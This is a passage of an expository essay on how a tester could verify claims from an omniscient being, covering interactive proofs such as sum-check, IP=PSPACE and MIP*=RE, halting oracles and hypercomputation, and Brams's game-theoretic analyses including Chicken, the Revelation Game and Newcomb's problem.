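where $\mu$ is the number of rounds, $d$ is the highest power of any unknown in the polynomial, and $|\mathbb{F}|$ is the number of values the tester picks from. Here that is $2\times 1/101$. If she used a prime just above a billion instead of 101, the risk would fall to about two in a billion. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) sets out the proof of soundness in enough formal detail for a computer to check it.

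The saving grows with the number of unknowns. With 100 unknowns, the sum has $2^{100}$ terms, more than $10^{30}$, but the tester needs only 100 rounds and still computes only one value of $g$ herself.

An honest being with a true claim always passes the small test, and a being with a false one passes at most 2 times in 101. A pass therefore gives a likelihood ratio of at least 50.5 in favour of the claim, while a pass on a forecasting test that an ignorant being knows how to fake may give a ratio of only 1.05. The tester can make the small test's ratio as high as she wants by using a larger prime, and she doesn't need to know how intelligent the being is.

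### From sums to chess

The protocol is useful because many claims that aren't about sums can be turned into sums. Suppose a puzzle consists of switches, each set to 0 or 1, and rules such as "at least one of $x$, $y$ and $z$ must be 1". That rule becomes the polynomial

$$1-(1-x)(1-y)(1-z),$$

which is 0 if all three switches are 0, and 1 otherwise. Multiplying the polynomials for all the rules gives 1 for a setting that obeys every rule and 0 for any other. The sum over all settings is then the number of solutions. If Merlin wants to prove that a puzzle has no solution, he has to prove that this sum is 0. (The tester should use a prime larger than the number of settings, so that the count can't wrap round to 0.) Arthur's seating problem can be put in this form, so Merlin can finally convince him that no plan exists.

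Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had given a reason to think this was impossible. If the being holds a string of $2^{10{,}000}$ digits and says that they are all 0, it can show the tester only a tiny fraction of them. Whatever she asks, someone could change one random digit to a 1, and she would almost certainly not notice. Sum-check avoids this problem because the tester has a short formula for the whole list of values. Changing the formula to alter one value would also alter its values at nearly all the other points she might check.

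Many facts an omniscient being would know are more like the arbitrary string. No short formula gives the contents of every drawer in a city, so if the being says that none of them contains a red button, the tester has to open drawers to check. Interactive proofs let her check only what follows from information she already has, such as the rules of chess.

Chess needs an extra step to keep the polynomial's powers low. "White can force a win" means that there is a move for White such that, for every reply by Black, there is another move for White, and so on. Roughly speaking, "there is" becomes a sum and "for every" becomes a product, since a product is 0 if any of its factors is. But each "for every" can double the highest power in the polynomial. After 50 of them it could be about $2^{50}$, and the being would need longer than the tester's lifetime to send the coefficients. Adi Shamir solved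 this by repeatedly replacing old unknowns with fresh copies before their powers could grow.

Babai describes how quickly this happened. On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan emailed a few friends to say that he had a method that used several provers. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan announced one for a single prover on 13 December, and Shamir announced his result on 26 December. Its short form is

$$\mathrm{IP}=\mathrm{PSPACE}.$$

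IP is the class of problems for which a prover can convince a quick verifier that the answer is yes. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with unlimited time and a moderate amount of memory, meaning an amount that grows like a fixed power of the size of the problem. Shamir proved that the two classes are the same. A tester who can do very little computing herself can therefore check the answer to anything that a computer with moderate memory could work out, even if the computer would need longer than the age of the universe.

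PSPACE describes how the need for memory grows with the size of the problem, so it applies to chess on a board of $n$ by $n$ squares and not to any single board. On the usual 8-by-8 board, whether White can force a win is one fixed fact, and a program that printed the right answer would "solve" the problem at once. Aaronson notes that the protocol still works for $n=8$. But the theorem guarantees only that the tester's work grows moderately as boards get bigger, so she can't work out from it how long she would need for this one.

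She also has to limit the length of the game. Tournament chess has the 50-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw if 50 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. With a moderate limit on the number of moves, chess on large boards is in PSPACE. Without any limit, it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in exponential time, and as far as anyone knows, a single prover can't prove the answers to such problems to a quick verifier.

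### A being that foresees the questions

The tester's random choices protect her. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains that a dishonest prover would have to guess the verifier's number to fake its polynomial. An omniscient being might already know that number and could then fake the polynomial without guessing.

Suppose the being knows in advance that the tester will pick 10 in the first round. It can claim that the total is 18 and send $90X+65$. The values at 0 and 1 are 65 and 155, which add up to 220, or 18 modulo 101. At 10 the value is 965, or 56 modulo 101, the same as the honest polynomial gives. The being can then tell the truth for the rest of the exchange and is certain to pass.

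So the protocol protects the tester against a liar of any intelligence, but not against one that has access to her future choices. Aaronson similarly remarks that if Merlin could look into Arthur's study and see which of the two networks Arthur started with, Merlin could pass every time, even if the networks had the same shape. The proof should convince Arthur only to the extent that he believes Merlin can't do this.

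The more seriously someone looking for omniscience takes the possibility that the being foresees everything, the less she learns about the claim from a pass, unless she also trusts the being to be honest. Tossing a coin only after the being has sent its polynomial would rule out ordinary spying, but not foreknowledge, unless there is no truth beforehand about how the coin will land.

For the same reason, a written record of the exchange shouldn't convince anyone else. A third person who reads that the tester picked 10 and then 7 can't tell whether she chose them at random after seeing the polynomials or agreed on them with the being beforehand.

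### Two provers in separate rooms

The tester can check even harder claims if she has two beings and can keep them apart. Aaronson compares this to a detective who puts two suspects in separate cells so they can't coordinate their stories.

Suppose she asks the first being 100 questions, then puts one of them, picked at random, to the second. If their answers differ, she rejects the claim. If even one of the first being's answers differs from what the second would say, she has at least a 1 per cent chance of catching it. If there is at least one such answer in each of 1,000 rounds, the two beings have at most about one chance in 23,000 of passing them all.

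The second being matters because it hasn't heard the other 99 questions. A single liar can shape each answer to fit the questions that came before it. The second being has to answer one question in isolation, so the first is safe only if it answers as though from a fixed list. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, compare such a list to a very long proof of a theorem that the verifier can rapidly check. They proved that

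$$\mathrm{MIP}=\mathrm{NEXP}.$$

MIP is the class of problems for which two or more separated provers can convince a quick verifier that the answer is yes. NEXP is like NP on a much larger scale. It contains the problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the solution may be exponentially long. For instance, a short set of rules might describe a Sudoku-like puzzle with $2^{100}$ squares. The tester couldn't read the solution in her lifetime, but two separated beings could convince her that one exists.

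This again assumes that the beings have limited access to facts. Two omniscient beings would each know what the tester had asked the other, so separating them would be useless. Even beings that can't communicate may be able to coordinate in some of these protocols if they share entangled quantum particles.

### Being able to do it again

If a being passes the test and the tester is sure that it couldn't foresee her choices, she can conclude that White can force a win from the opening position. She doesn't learn from this how well the being plays. Andy D, a commenter on Aaronson's post, pointed out that there might be a clever strategy from the opening position that needs no godlike computation once somebody has thought of it. He argued that God should be able to play perfectly from any position, however messy.

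The tester could therefore ask about other positions. In the middle of a game, she could have the being pick a move and prove that White can still force a win afterwards. If the being could do this every time, she could use its moves to beat Kasparov.

In *Proving Computational Ability*, Bellare and Goldreich (1992) similarly define ability by what somebody else could do with the prover. Their main example is a function $f$ that scrambles strings of 0s and 1s. Every string is the scrambled form of exactly one string, and scrambling is easy but unscrambling is hard. The tester picks a random string $v$ and asks for the string $y$ that $f$ turns into $v$. She can check the reply by scrambling it and seeing whether she gets $v$. She has never known $y$, so the being can't have read it in her notes or her face.

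For the test to count as a proof of ability, there must be a procedure, called an extractor, that can unscramble strings by putting questions to the prover. If the prover passes the test with probability $p$, the extractor must succeed within an average number of steps of at most

$$\frac{|x|^c}{p-\kappa},$$

where $|x|$ is the length of the description of $f$, $c$ is a constant and $\kappa$ is the error that the test allows. In this example $\kappa$ is 0. A being that can unscramble one random string in ten counts as having the ability, but the extractor will need about ten times as long as it would with a being that never fails, because it has to keep trying new strings.

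In a harder version of the test, the tester sends many strings at once, and the being must unscramble all of them. If the strings are 100 digits long, the tester sends 200 strings. A being that can unscramble only half of all strings will pass with probability $2^{-200}$.

The being's ability may come from enormous computing power or from a secret. Some scrambling functions have a trapdoor, a piece of information that makes unscrambling easy, and whoever designed the function may have kept it. Similarly, anyone can factor a 500-digit number if he made it by multiplying two primes. The tester should therefore choose the problem herself.

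In another comment on Aaronson's post, someone suggested that the bearded man could prove himself by finding two files with the same hash. Aaronson replied that the crowd should at least pick a hash function that the man didn't know in advance. Otherwise he might just be a prophet who had talked to God in the past. Fresh questions rule out a memorised answer, but not a prophet who can still ask God for help.

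### From most cases to every case

A test on random problems shows how the being does on typical ones, but the being could still fail on a few that the tester is unlikely to pick. For some problems, the tester can get around this. Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, call a function random-self-reducible if one can quickly work out its value for any case from its values for one or more random cases.

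The polynomial $g(x,y)=2x+xy+3$ is an example. Suppose the tester wants to know $g(10,7)$ modulo 101, and the being is right about most pairs of numbers but perhaps not about this one. She picks two random numbers, say 4 and 9, and adds them to 10 and 7 once, twice and three times. This gives the pairs (14, 16), (18, 25) and (22, 34). She asks the being for $g$ at each, and it replies 53, 85 and 88. Along this line of points $g$ is a quadratic, so three values are enough to work out the one she wants:

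$$3\times 53-3\times 85+88=-8,$$

which is 93 modulo 101, the right answer.

Each of the three pairs, on its own, is equally likely to be any pair, so the being cannot tell from any one of them that she is interested in (10, 7). If the being is wrong about 1 per cent of pairs, all three replies will be right at least 97 per cent of the time. By repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result, she can get a reliable answer for every case from a being that is right about only most of them.

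The tester could never distinguish a perfect being from a nearly perfect one by counting right answers. For questions of this kind she doesn't need to, because she can turn the nearly perfect being into a source that is almost never wrong about any of them.

Andy D suggested using this property to show that the bearded man had mastered a whole game. Trevisan and Vadhan give the idea firmer support by describing a PSPACE-complete problem with a closely related property, self-correctibility. Because the problem is PSPACE-complete, one can quickly translate every problem in PSPACE into it. If a being can solve most random cases of this problem, the tester can use its answers to solve any case of any problem in PSPACE, up to the size she has tested. That includes every position on a large chessboard, given a moderate limit on moves.

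Feigenbaum and Fortnow show that the hardest problems in NP probably lack this property, at least if the tester must choose all her random cases before hearing any replies. Arthur's seating problem is one of these, so a being that did well on random groups of knights might still fail on an unusually hard one. Arthur could instead test it on a harder problem that does have the property, and translate his seating problem into that one.

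### Why no proof shows unlimited power

The tester can't infer that the being is all-powerful, however many such tests it passes. In the sum-check example, her choices determine an honest being's replies, so once she has picked 10, it must send $23+10Y$. A schoolchild with a pencil could work out the same reply as God, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

The same is true of much harder interactive proofs. According to Babai, Feldman showed that for every problem in IP, a prover with a moderate amount of memory can convince the tester of anything that an all-powerful prover could. A being that could tell, for any program, whether it will ever stop, which no computer can do, would have no advantage in these proofs.

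A computation that needs only moderate memory can still take an immense amount of work. With 100 unknowns, a computer could add up the $2^{100}$ values one at a time while storing only the running total and its place in the list. At a billion values a second, this would take about 40 trillion years. If the being replies within a minute, the tester can tell that it isn't doing the sum this way on any ordinary computer.

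The being might not need vast computing power to solve these problems. Nobody has proved that P and PSPACE are different, so there could be a quick method for all of them that people haven't found. If so, the being might be an ordinary computer with a very good program, and the tester would have learned only that it knows a method she doesn't, which is impressive but far from omniscience.

When another commenter suggested that people can only tell apart gods of much lower rank, Aaronson agreed that this was his point. The tester can find out in this way that the being is at least as capable as a certain kind of computer, but not that it is more capable than every computer.

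With two separated beings, she can set problems that are known to be hard. For example, mathematicians have proved that no quick method solves chess on boards of every size when the number of moves is unlimited. Babai, Fortnow and Lund's result covers this problem, but it also shows that two provers with exponential time can prove the answers, so neither being needs to be omniscient.

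## Questions that no computer can answer

Interactive proofs let the tester check very hard answers, but a computer with enough time could have found all of those answers itself. An omniscient being would also know things that no computer can work out, so questions about those things seem like the ideal test. In 1958, the logician Martin Davis asked how we can ever exclude the possibility that visitors, perhaps from another planet, will one day present us with a device or "oracle" that computes what no computer can (quoted in Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil, *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, 2007).

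### Programs that never stop

Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a program goes through these even numbers in order, looking for two primes that add up to each (4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5), and halts only if it reaches a number with no such pair. The program therefore halts if the conjecture is false and runs forever if it is true.

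The tester asks the being whether the program will ever halt, then runs it to check the answer.

| The being's answer | If it is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "It halts" | The program stops one day | The program runs on, and she never finds out |
| "It never halts" | The program runs on, and she never finds out | The program stops one day |

She can't confirm "it never halts" by waiting. Computers have checked every even number up to four billion billion without finding an exception, but there might be a larger one. A proof of the conjecture would show that this program never halts, but no single method can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

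Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will halt. Ord sets out the argument in *Hypercomputation*. Suppose a program H could do this. Then someone could write another program, Contrary, that reads the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. Contrary runs forever if that program halts, and stops if it doesn't. Given its own text, Contrary would halt if and only if it didn't, which is impossible, so H can't exist. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that does what H was supposed to do.

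Turing proved that no computer can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. But a tester can ask about only a finite number of programs, and a computer could be right about all of those. For the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, for example, either a computer that prints "halts" or one that prints "never halts" is right.

### Tests for an oracle

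Leitsch and colleagues treat the device as a sealed box. The tester sees only its inputs and outputs, and has to decide from them whether the device is more powerful than any computer.

Correct answers to puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check would show at most that the being is fast, since a computer could solve them by trying every possibility. Even the being's speed is hard to establish. The agent would have to show that its working time grows no faster than a fixed power of the puzzle's size, for puzzles of every size. If she doesn't know which power to expect, any finite list of timings is consistent with that kind of growth. Interactive proofs would let her set harder problems, but a computer with moderate memory could give the same replies.

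She could also ask for the digits of Gregory Chaitin's number Omega, the probability that a program will halt if its bits are chosen by coin tosses. Someone who knew the first $n$ binary digits could find out which programs of up to $n$ bits halt by running all programs side by side and adding up the probabilities of those that had halted, until the total reached the value given by the digits. Any program of up to $n$ bits still running then would never halt, because its probability would push the total too high. According to Leitsch and colleagues, a program that decides Goldbach's conjecture needs no more than 3,484 bits on one particular computer, and the being could write that many digits of Omega on about a page.

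If the being's digits make Omega too small, the tester's running total will eventually exceed the claimed value and expose the error. If they make it too large, the total will never reach it, and she will wait forever. She could run statistical tests for randomness, since Omega's digits are random in a technical sense, but coin tosses would pass those tests too.

A second device might fail to reveal errors in the first, because both could contain the same faulty program. The tester would also have no better reason to trust the second device.

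Leitsch and colleagues' best suggestion is to test the box on programs whose behaviour people have already proved. One wrong answer would show that the box was not a reliable oracle. They also suggest timing the answers. A computer that searches for proofs should usually take longer when the proofs are harder to find, so a box that took the same time over every question would not be behaving like an ordinary proof system. But a being could also take the same time over every question if it had memorised the answers, or if it worked quickly and always waited an hour before replying.

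The tester could instead demand a proof with every answer. Suppose there were a reliable proof system, checkable by computer, in which every program that never halts had a proof that it never halts. A computer could then determine whether any program halts by running it while searching through all possible proofs in order, since either the program would stop or the proof would turn up. But this would solve the halting problem, which no computer can do. So whatever such system the tester accepts, some programs never halt but have no proof of this that even an omniscient being could give her.

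If a program halts, there is always a proof that it halts, since a record of the complete run is one. But the proof may be far too long to read. Leitsch and colleagues show that no computer can calculate, from the length of a claim, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If a computer could calculate such a limit for claims that a program halts, it could search all the proofs up to that length and conclude that any program without one never halts.

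### Why a finite exam is not enough

Chow (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, reports a general argument, which Davis attributes to the logician Dana Scott, that a finite number of finite measurements can't verify that a device solves the halting problem. Davis (2006), in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, imagines engineers unveiling a machine that they guarantee will print an infinite sequence no computer could produce. However long the audience watches, it sees only finitely many terms, and a computer could have printed those.

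The same is true of any exam that the tester could set for a single being, even if her later questions depend on its earlier replies. Suppose she asks at most 20 questions, each coded in 10 bits, and then passes or fails it. A table with a reply for every possible series of up to 20 questions would be finite, with about $1.6\times10^{60}$ entries. An oracle that always gives the same reply in the same situation would follow one such table, so a being that merely read out the table would pass exactly as often. If the oracle sometimes chose its replies at random, at least one table would do as well as the oracle did on average.

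A being can also pass the exam without a table from an oracle. If the tester marks the exam by a fixed procedure that a computer could carry out, a computer given that procedure could go through every possible conversation and pick the replies most likely to pass, whether or not they were true. The search might take longer than the age of the universe, so passing quickly would still be impressive.

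The being could cheat more easily by running each program for longer than the tester ever could and answering "never halts" if it was still going. She could expose this with a program that counts to $10^{100}$ and stops, since she can tell that it halts without running it. The being would therefore also need to search for proofs, and search further than she can. It would then agree with her about every program whose behaviour she could establish, and although it would still be wrong about some others, she couldn't find out which.

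A commenter in the online discussion *The laws of physics as we understand them appear to be computable* raises the same difficulty, that a device might be right about every program people can check while only using good rules of thumb.

Chow worries that Scott's argument proves too much, because a finite number of measurements can't verify that a pocket calculator multiplies correctly either. But if a calculator went through every possible multiplication in turn, the tester could check each product and would eventually catch any mistake. Leshem (2006), in *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis*, proved that she can't do anything comparable with a halting oracle, even with endless time. Suppose the box goes through all programs in order. After each answer, the tester follows some computable procedure to declare the box genuine or fake, and she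 may change her mind as often as she likes. No procedure will always settle on "genuine" if every answer is right and on "fake" if any is wrong.

Suppose there were such a procedure. Given the right answers, it would yield "genuine" every time from some point on, say from the thousandth answer. Given any list with an error, it would yield "fake" at some point after the thousandth answer. A computer could then find the right answers without the box. It would write out all possible strings of answers, of increasing length, and discard a string whenever the procedure yielded "fake" after the thousandth answer. Eventually it would have discarded every string with a given wrong beginning, because if some survived at every length, an infinite list with that beginning would survive too, and the procedure would have to yield "fake" for that list at some point. The remaining strings would show the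 right answers, one after another, and the computer would have solved the halting problem.

### Two entangled beings

The tester could check harder claims when she questioned two beings in separate rooms. If they share entangled quantum particles, their measurements can give results that match more closely than any agreement made beforehand would allow, though they still can't send each other messages. This might seem only to help them cheat. In Henry Yuen's fable *A visit from Alice and Bob*, two strangers explain to a suspicious householder that it also lets them prove more. In 2020, Yuen and four colleagues (Ji, Natarajan, Vidick and Wright) showed how much more:

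$$\mathrm{MIP}^*=\mathrm{RE}.$$

MIP* is the class of problems for which separated provers who share entanglement can convince a quick verifier that the answer is yes. RE is the class of problems, such as whether a given program halts, for which a computer can confirm a yes answer in finite time, however long.

Lin (2025), in *MIPco = coRE*, explains the result using a game. Given any program, the tester can quickly design a game in which she sends each being one question and uses their two answers to decide whether they win. The beings can win every time if the program halts, but will win less than half the time if it never does, whatever strategy they use. If they win 20 separate games in a row, she can be confident that the program halts, since the chance of this would otherwise be less than one in a million. Her work depends on the program's length and not on how long it runs, so she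 could confirm that a program halts even if it would outlast the Sun.

She still couldn't conclude that the beings have a halting oracle. To win, they need enough entangled particles and must know which measurements to make. If the program halts, a computer can find suitable measurements by trying finite strategies one after another until one wins more than half the time. Two beings with a powerful enough ordinary computer could therefore pass, although, in the original construction, the entanglement they need grows with the program's running time.

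They also cannot prove in these games that a program never halts. Lin shows that they could under a broader mathematical model of entanglement, called the commuting operator model. Nobody has established that nature allows this kind of entanglement, and the known game that could reveal it has about $10^{20}$ possible questions and answers, too many for an experiment. Even if the two beings shared such entanglement, each proof would cover only one program.

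### A theory of the mechanism

The tester might do better to find out how the being gets its answers. On a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, a sceptic asked how anyone could prove that a device always solves the halting problem. Joe Shipman (1998), in *Church-Turing hypothesis*, answered that we could do it as we do for an ordinary computer, with the help of a physical theory. We trust a calculator with pairs of numbers nobody has tried on it because we know how its circuits work, and the physics of circuits has passed many other tests. If an equally well-tested theory implied that a device solved the halting problem, we could believe that too.

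People have imagined several such devices. Svozil's *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation* quotes the mathematician Hermann Weyl on a machine that takes half a minute over its first step, a quarter of a minute over the next, and so on. Within a minute, it could check every even number above 2 and sound an alarm if it found an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *can somebody explain this to me* describes a device based on general relativity. Einstein's equations allow spacetimes in which a computer could run forever along one path, while an observer elsewhere would wait only a finite time for any signal that it had halted. Shipman later gave the example of a constant of nature, such as the ratio of two half-lives, that mathematicians could define but whose digits no computer could calculate.

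Vorobey (1998), the sceptic in the same exchange, was not convinced and replied that we trust a computer's answers because we can prove its algorithm correct, and that this proof involves no physics. He imagined giving a modern computer, in a sealed box, to the nineteenth-century mathematician Cauchy. Cauchy might invent a physical theory of why the box was always right, but he probably wouldn't accept the theory as a proof.

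Vorobey is right about algorithms, but we also have to believe that a particular machine is carrying out the algorithm, and for that we rely on physics. The two cases still differ, according to Ord because we can trace an ordinary computation by hand. A person who doubts a calculator's answer can work out the product on paper, but she can't check an infinite search that way.

Chow makes a stronger objection. Suppose the device indicates that a search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory will never halt. Chow points out that the tester can't tell whether the axioms are consistent, or whether they are inconsistent and the physical theory has made a false prediction. In a later message, he adds that we trust physical theories only within the range where we can test them. If a computer works at 0, 20 and 40 degrees, it will probably work at 30, but it would be rash to assume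 that it works at 100. He expects any device that solves the halting problem to involve something infinite, which no range of experiments can cover.

By the time Weyl's machine reached the number 302, each step would have to be shorter than the Planck time, about $5\times10^{-44}$ seconds, and nobody has tested physics on that scale. Shipman's constant would be impossible to measure precisely enough. Measuring a ratio of half-lives to $n$ binary digits means counting roughly $4^n$ radioactive decays, because the random error shrinks only with the square root of the count. If the constant were Omega, the 3,484 digits needed to settle Goldbach's conjecture would require about $10^{2098}$ decays, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Shipman himself thought this was a poor kind of device and hoped that physics might allow something more practical.

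Ord asks whether Chow would still refuse to trust a machine that people had used for a thousand years without noticing an error, and whose workings they understood through physics established for just as long. It would be unreasonable to give its answers no weight. But a rival theory, in which the machine's internal process breaks down after $10^{100}$ steps, could explain the same thousand years of success, and it would make the machine wrong about some programs that halt later. The tester may prefer the theory without a breakdown because it is simpler, but she can't be more confident that the machine is right about every program than she is that it never breaks down. Shipman's reply therefore shows that the tester could have good reasons to believe in a halting oracle, although they would be weaker than her reasons for trusting a calculator.

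The tester could apply Shipman's reply to the being only if she could examine how it gets from a program to an answer. The theory that explains this process should also have passed tests that don't depend on the being's word. Chow says a mechanism might convince him if it relied only on conditions that are untested rather than untestable, but he doubts anyone will find one. The tester would also need to know that the being really used the mechanism and reported its results honestly. If the being knows every truth by immediate awareness, as William Alston suggested God does, it may have no mechanism for her to examine.

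A halting oracle might not know which card is in the tester's drawer, and it couldn't answer every mathematical question. Turing's argument also applies to programs that can consult the oracle while they run. If the oracle could tell which of these programs halt, someone could rewrite Contrary to consult it and do the opposite of what it predicts. A stronger oracle could answer for all of these programs, but not for programs that consult the stronger oracle, and so on without end.

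## How an omniscient player would behave in games

Besides judging the being by its answers, the tester could watch how it behaves when the two of them want different things. Steven Brams, a political scientist at New York University, asks in *Superior Beings* (1983, second edition 2007) whether a being with supernatural powers would act differently from us, and whether we could know that it did. He uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, to work out what would follow if a being had certain powers and wanted certain things. He stresses that the book is not science, because he can't conceive of an experiment that would test claims about God.

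Most of his games have two players with two choices each, which makes four possible outcomes. Each player ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The numbers give only the order, so a player may like 4 slightly more than 3 or vastly more. In these games, an omniscient player foresees what the other player will choose and picks the best reply, and the other player knows this.

### Chicken

Suppose the tester and the being drive straight at each other, and each can either swerve or keep going. Each most wants the other to give way, and least wants a crash. In this table, the being's rank comes first:

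| | Tester swerves | Tester drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Being swerves | (3,3) | (2,4) |
| Being drives straight | (4,2) | (1,1) |

If neither driver can foresee the other's choice, neither has an option that is best in every case, because each does better by driving straight if the other swerves and by swerving if the other doesn't. But if the being foresees that the tester will swerve, it will drive straight, and she will get 2. If it foresees that she will drive straight, it will swerve to get 2 rather than 1, and she will get 4. So she drives straight, and the being has to swerve. Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience.

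In a game of chicken, the being's foresight puts it in the position of a player who moves second. The tester could put an ordinary driver in the same position by throwing her steering wheel out of the window where he can see it. If the being swerves, she can't infer that it foresaw anything, because an ordinary driver would also swerve if he saw the wheel or lost his nerve.

Gizmodo's *Why an omniscient foe will always lose a game of chicken* overstates the point in its title. If the tester knew that the being never swerved, whatever it foresaw, she would have to swerve. A being that expected to meet many opponents might well adopt that policy. The paradox is also uncommon. There are 78 different games of this size, if we ignore how the players and their choices are labeled. Brams finds in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* that only Chicken and five others allow an ordinary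 player to get her best outcome at an omniscient player's expense. In two more, she can't get her best outcome, but she can get one that she ranks higher than the omniscient player does.

Brams's solution to the paradox is to let the players take turns changing their choices. Suppose both are swerving, at (3,3), and the being considers driving straight. The tester could then drive straight too, and the being would have to swerve again to avoid the worst outcome, ending with 2. If it looks that far ahead, it will keep swerving and stay at 3. This suits a long dispute between governments better than two cars, because drivers can't undo a crash. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues against Brams that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, in which each player chooses only once. He concludes that omniscience is a strategic asset in some games and a liability in others.

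The tester can learn much more from Chicken if she stops trying to win. She could make each choice by tossing a coin in private, and both players could write down their choices and reveal them together. A being that foresees her choices and wants to win will do the opposite every time. One that doesn't foresee them can only guess, as with her hidden coin tosses earlier.

Matching pennies would work just as well. Each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ, so a player who can predict the other's choice will win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* uses this game to explain why players randomise.

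### The Revelation Game

There are also games in which foresight would never show, however many times the tester played. Brams (1982), in *Belief in God*, describes one that he later called the Revelation Game. A superior being chooses whether to reveal itself, and a person chooses whether to believe that it exists. The being mainly wants the person to believe, but would rather not reveal itself. The person mainly wants the evidence to support her opinion, but would rather believe than not. These goals produce the following ranks, again with the being's first:

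| | Person believes | Person doesn't believe |
|---|---|---|
| Being reveals itself | (3,4) | (1,1) |
| Being stays hidden | (4,2) | (2,3) |

The being does better by staying hidden whether the person believes (4 rather than 3) or not (2 rather than 1). She knows its preferences, so she expects it to stay hidden, and she then does better not to believe (3 rather than 2). They end at (2,3), although both would prefer (3,4). They can't just agree on (3,4), because once she believed, the being would gain by hiding.

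Omniscience doesn't help the being in this game. It stays hidden whichever choice it foresees, so it behaves just as a being without foresight would. The outcome would improve if the person were omniscient instead. She would believe only if she foresaw that the being would reveal itself, and the being, knowing this, would do so.

Letting the players take turns also changes the result. In *The revelation game* (2011), Brams starts them at (2,3). The being reveals itself, which is briefly the worst outcome for both, and the person then starts to believe. The being doesn't hide again, because it can see that she would stop believing and they would be back where they started. This assumes that a being can undo a revelation, which Brams suggests is possible over a long period, as people forget and begin to doubt.

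A reader of that article objected that silence is not evidence that God doesn't exist, so staying hidden can't confirm anyone's disbelief. In the 1982 paper, Brams had interpreted "don't believe" as suspending judgement, which makes the ranking easier to accept. An agnostic who sees no evidence might prefer an open mind to an unsupported belief, but she can't tell a being that hides from one that doesn't exist.

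### When the outcome reveals nothing

Brams calls a game undecidable when the human player can't tell from it whether she is playing a superior being. (In computing, the word instead means that no program can work out the answer.) A game is undecidable in Brams's sense if the being can do no better than an ordinary player in its position. If both kinds of player would certainly reach the same outcome, the likelihood ratio is 1.

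To find out how common this is, Brams considers in *Superior Beings* the 57 games of conflict, out of 78 games in all, in which no outcome is best for both players. In the other 21, both players can get what they most want, so neither needs special powers. Brams counts 24 of the 57 as undecidable or semi-undecidable. Adding seven games that he calls fair, which end at (3,3), gives 31 games in which no kind of power is effective. The book's appendix lists these 31 games and the other 26, in which at least one power makes a difference.

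The powers he counts are not forms of knowledge. A player with moving power can keep changing its choice until the other player has to stop. A player with staying power can wait for the other to choose first, and one with threat power can make threats over repeated games. Omniscience gives a being no advantage in the Revelation Game, but a being with moving power can go on appearing and hiding until the person gives up. She will have to stop at (1,1) or (4,2), and will choose (4,2), the being's best outcome.

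We therefore can't tell from the 31 games how often omniscience would go unnoticed. If the tester picks one of the other 26 and the being does unusually well, she has evidence of power, which ordinary people and governments also have to varying degrees. Some of the 57 games may be common in life and others very rare, so the share of real conflicts that would be undecidable could differ from 54 per cent (31 out of 57).

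A being could also deliberately make itself hard to recognise. Crisman (2016), in *Game Theory Meets the Bible*, describes another of Brams's games, in which the being wants above all to remain unknowable and the person wants to be right about whether it is knowable. The being stays unknowable, and the person has no reason to investigate. Crisman also discusses a being that can detect the other player's choice only some of the time. In certain games, this being should sometimes ignore what it detects and act at random. It would then look capricious, and the tester might wrongly conclude that it had no foresight.

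### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a different test of prediction, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The tester sees two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The being has put $1 million in the second if it predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. It has nearly always been right about other people. She now has to choose:

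| | It predicted one box | It predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One argument for taking both boxes is that the million dollars is already there or it isn't, and either way she gets $1,000 more by taking both. The argument for taking only one is that people who do so nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Philosophers still disagree about which is right.

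The argument for taking one box doesn't need a perfect predictor. Suppose the being is right with probability $p$, whichever choice she makes. On average, one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000p$ dollars, and both are worth $1{,}000+1{,}000{,}000(1-p)$. At 99 per cent accuracy this is $990,000 against $11,000, and at 100 per cent it is $1,000,000 against $1,000. One box is worth more on average at any accuracy above 50.05 per cent, so going from 99 to 100 per cent doesn't change which choice has the higher average.

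Someone who takes both boxes because the money is already there will do the same whether the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time or 99.9999 per cent. Some people who accept this reasoning make an exception for a predictor that cannot be wrong, since getting $0 or $1,001,000 is then impossible. But an omniscient being might merely happen never to be wrong, in which case the exception would not apply. No record of past predictions could show the tester that the being was infallible, so it would be strange for her choice to depend on whether it was.

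A good prediction record may be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 900 of the last 1,000 players took one box. A being that always predicted one box would have been right 90 per cent of the time while knowing nothing about any of them, and a tester who took both boxes would get $1,001,000. She should therefore check separately how often it was right about the people who took both. If it was right about nearly all of them too, it can tell the two kinds of people apart, but it may do this by judging character well or by asking their friends. It may also add or remove the money after people have chosen, so somebody she trusts should guard the boxes.

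In Newcomb's problem, the finite agent could toss a coin to decide, as in Chicken, so that the being could not predict her choice just by judging her character. Nozick's version discourages this, because the being leaves the second box empty if it predicts that she will choose at random.

Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, study other games in which one player predicts the other's choice. In some of them foresight helps both players, as in this one, where the being's rank again comes first:

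| | Tester picks A | Tester picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Being picks A | (4,3) | (2,4) |
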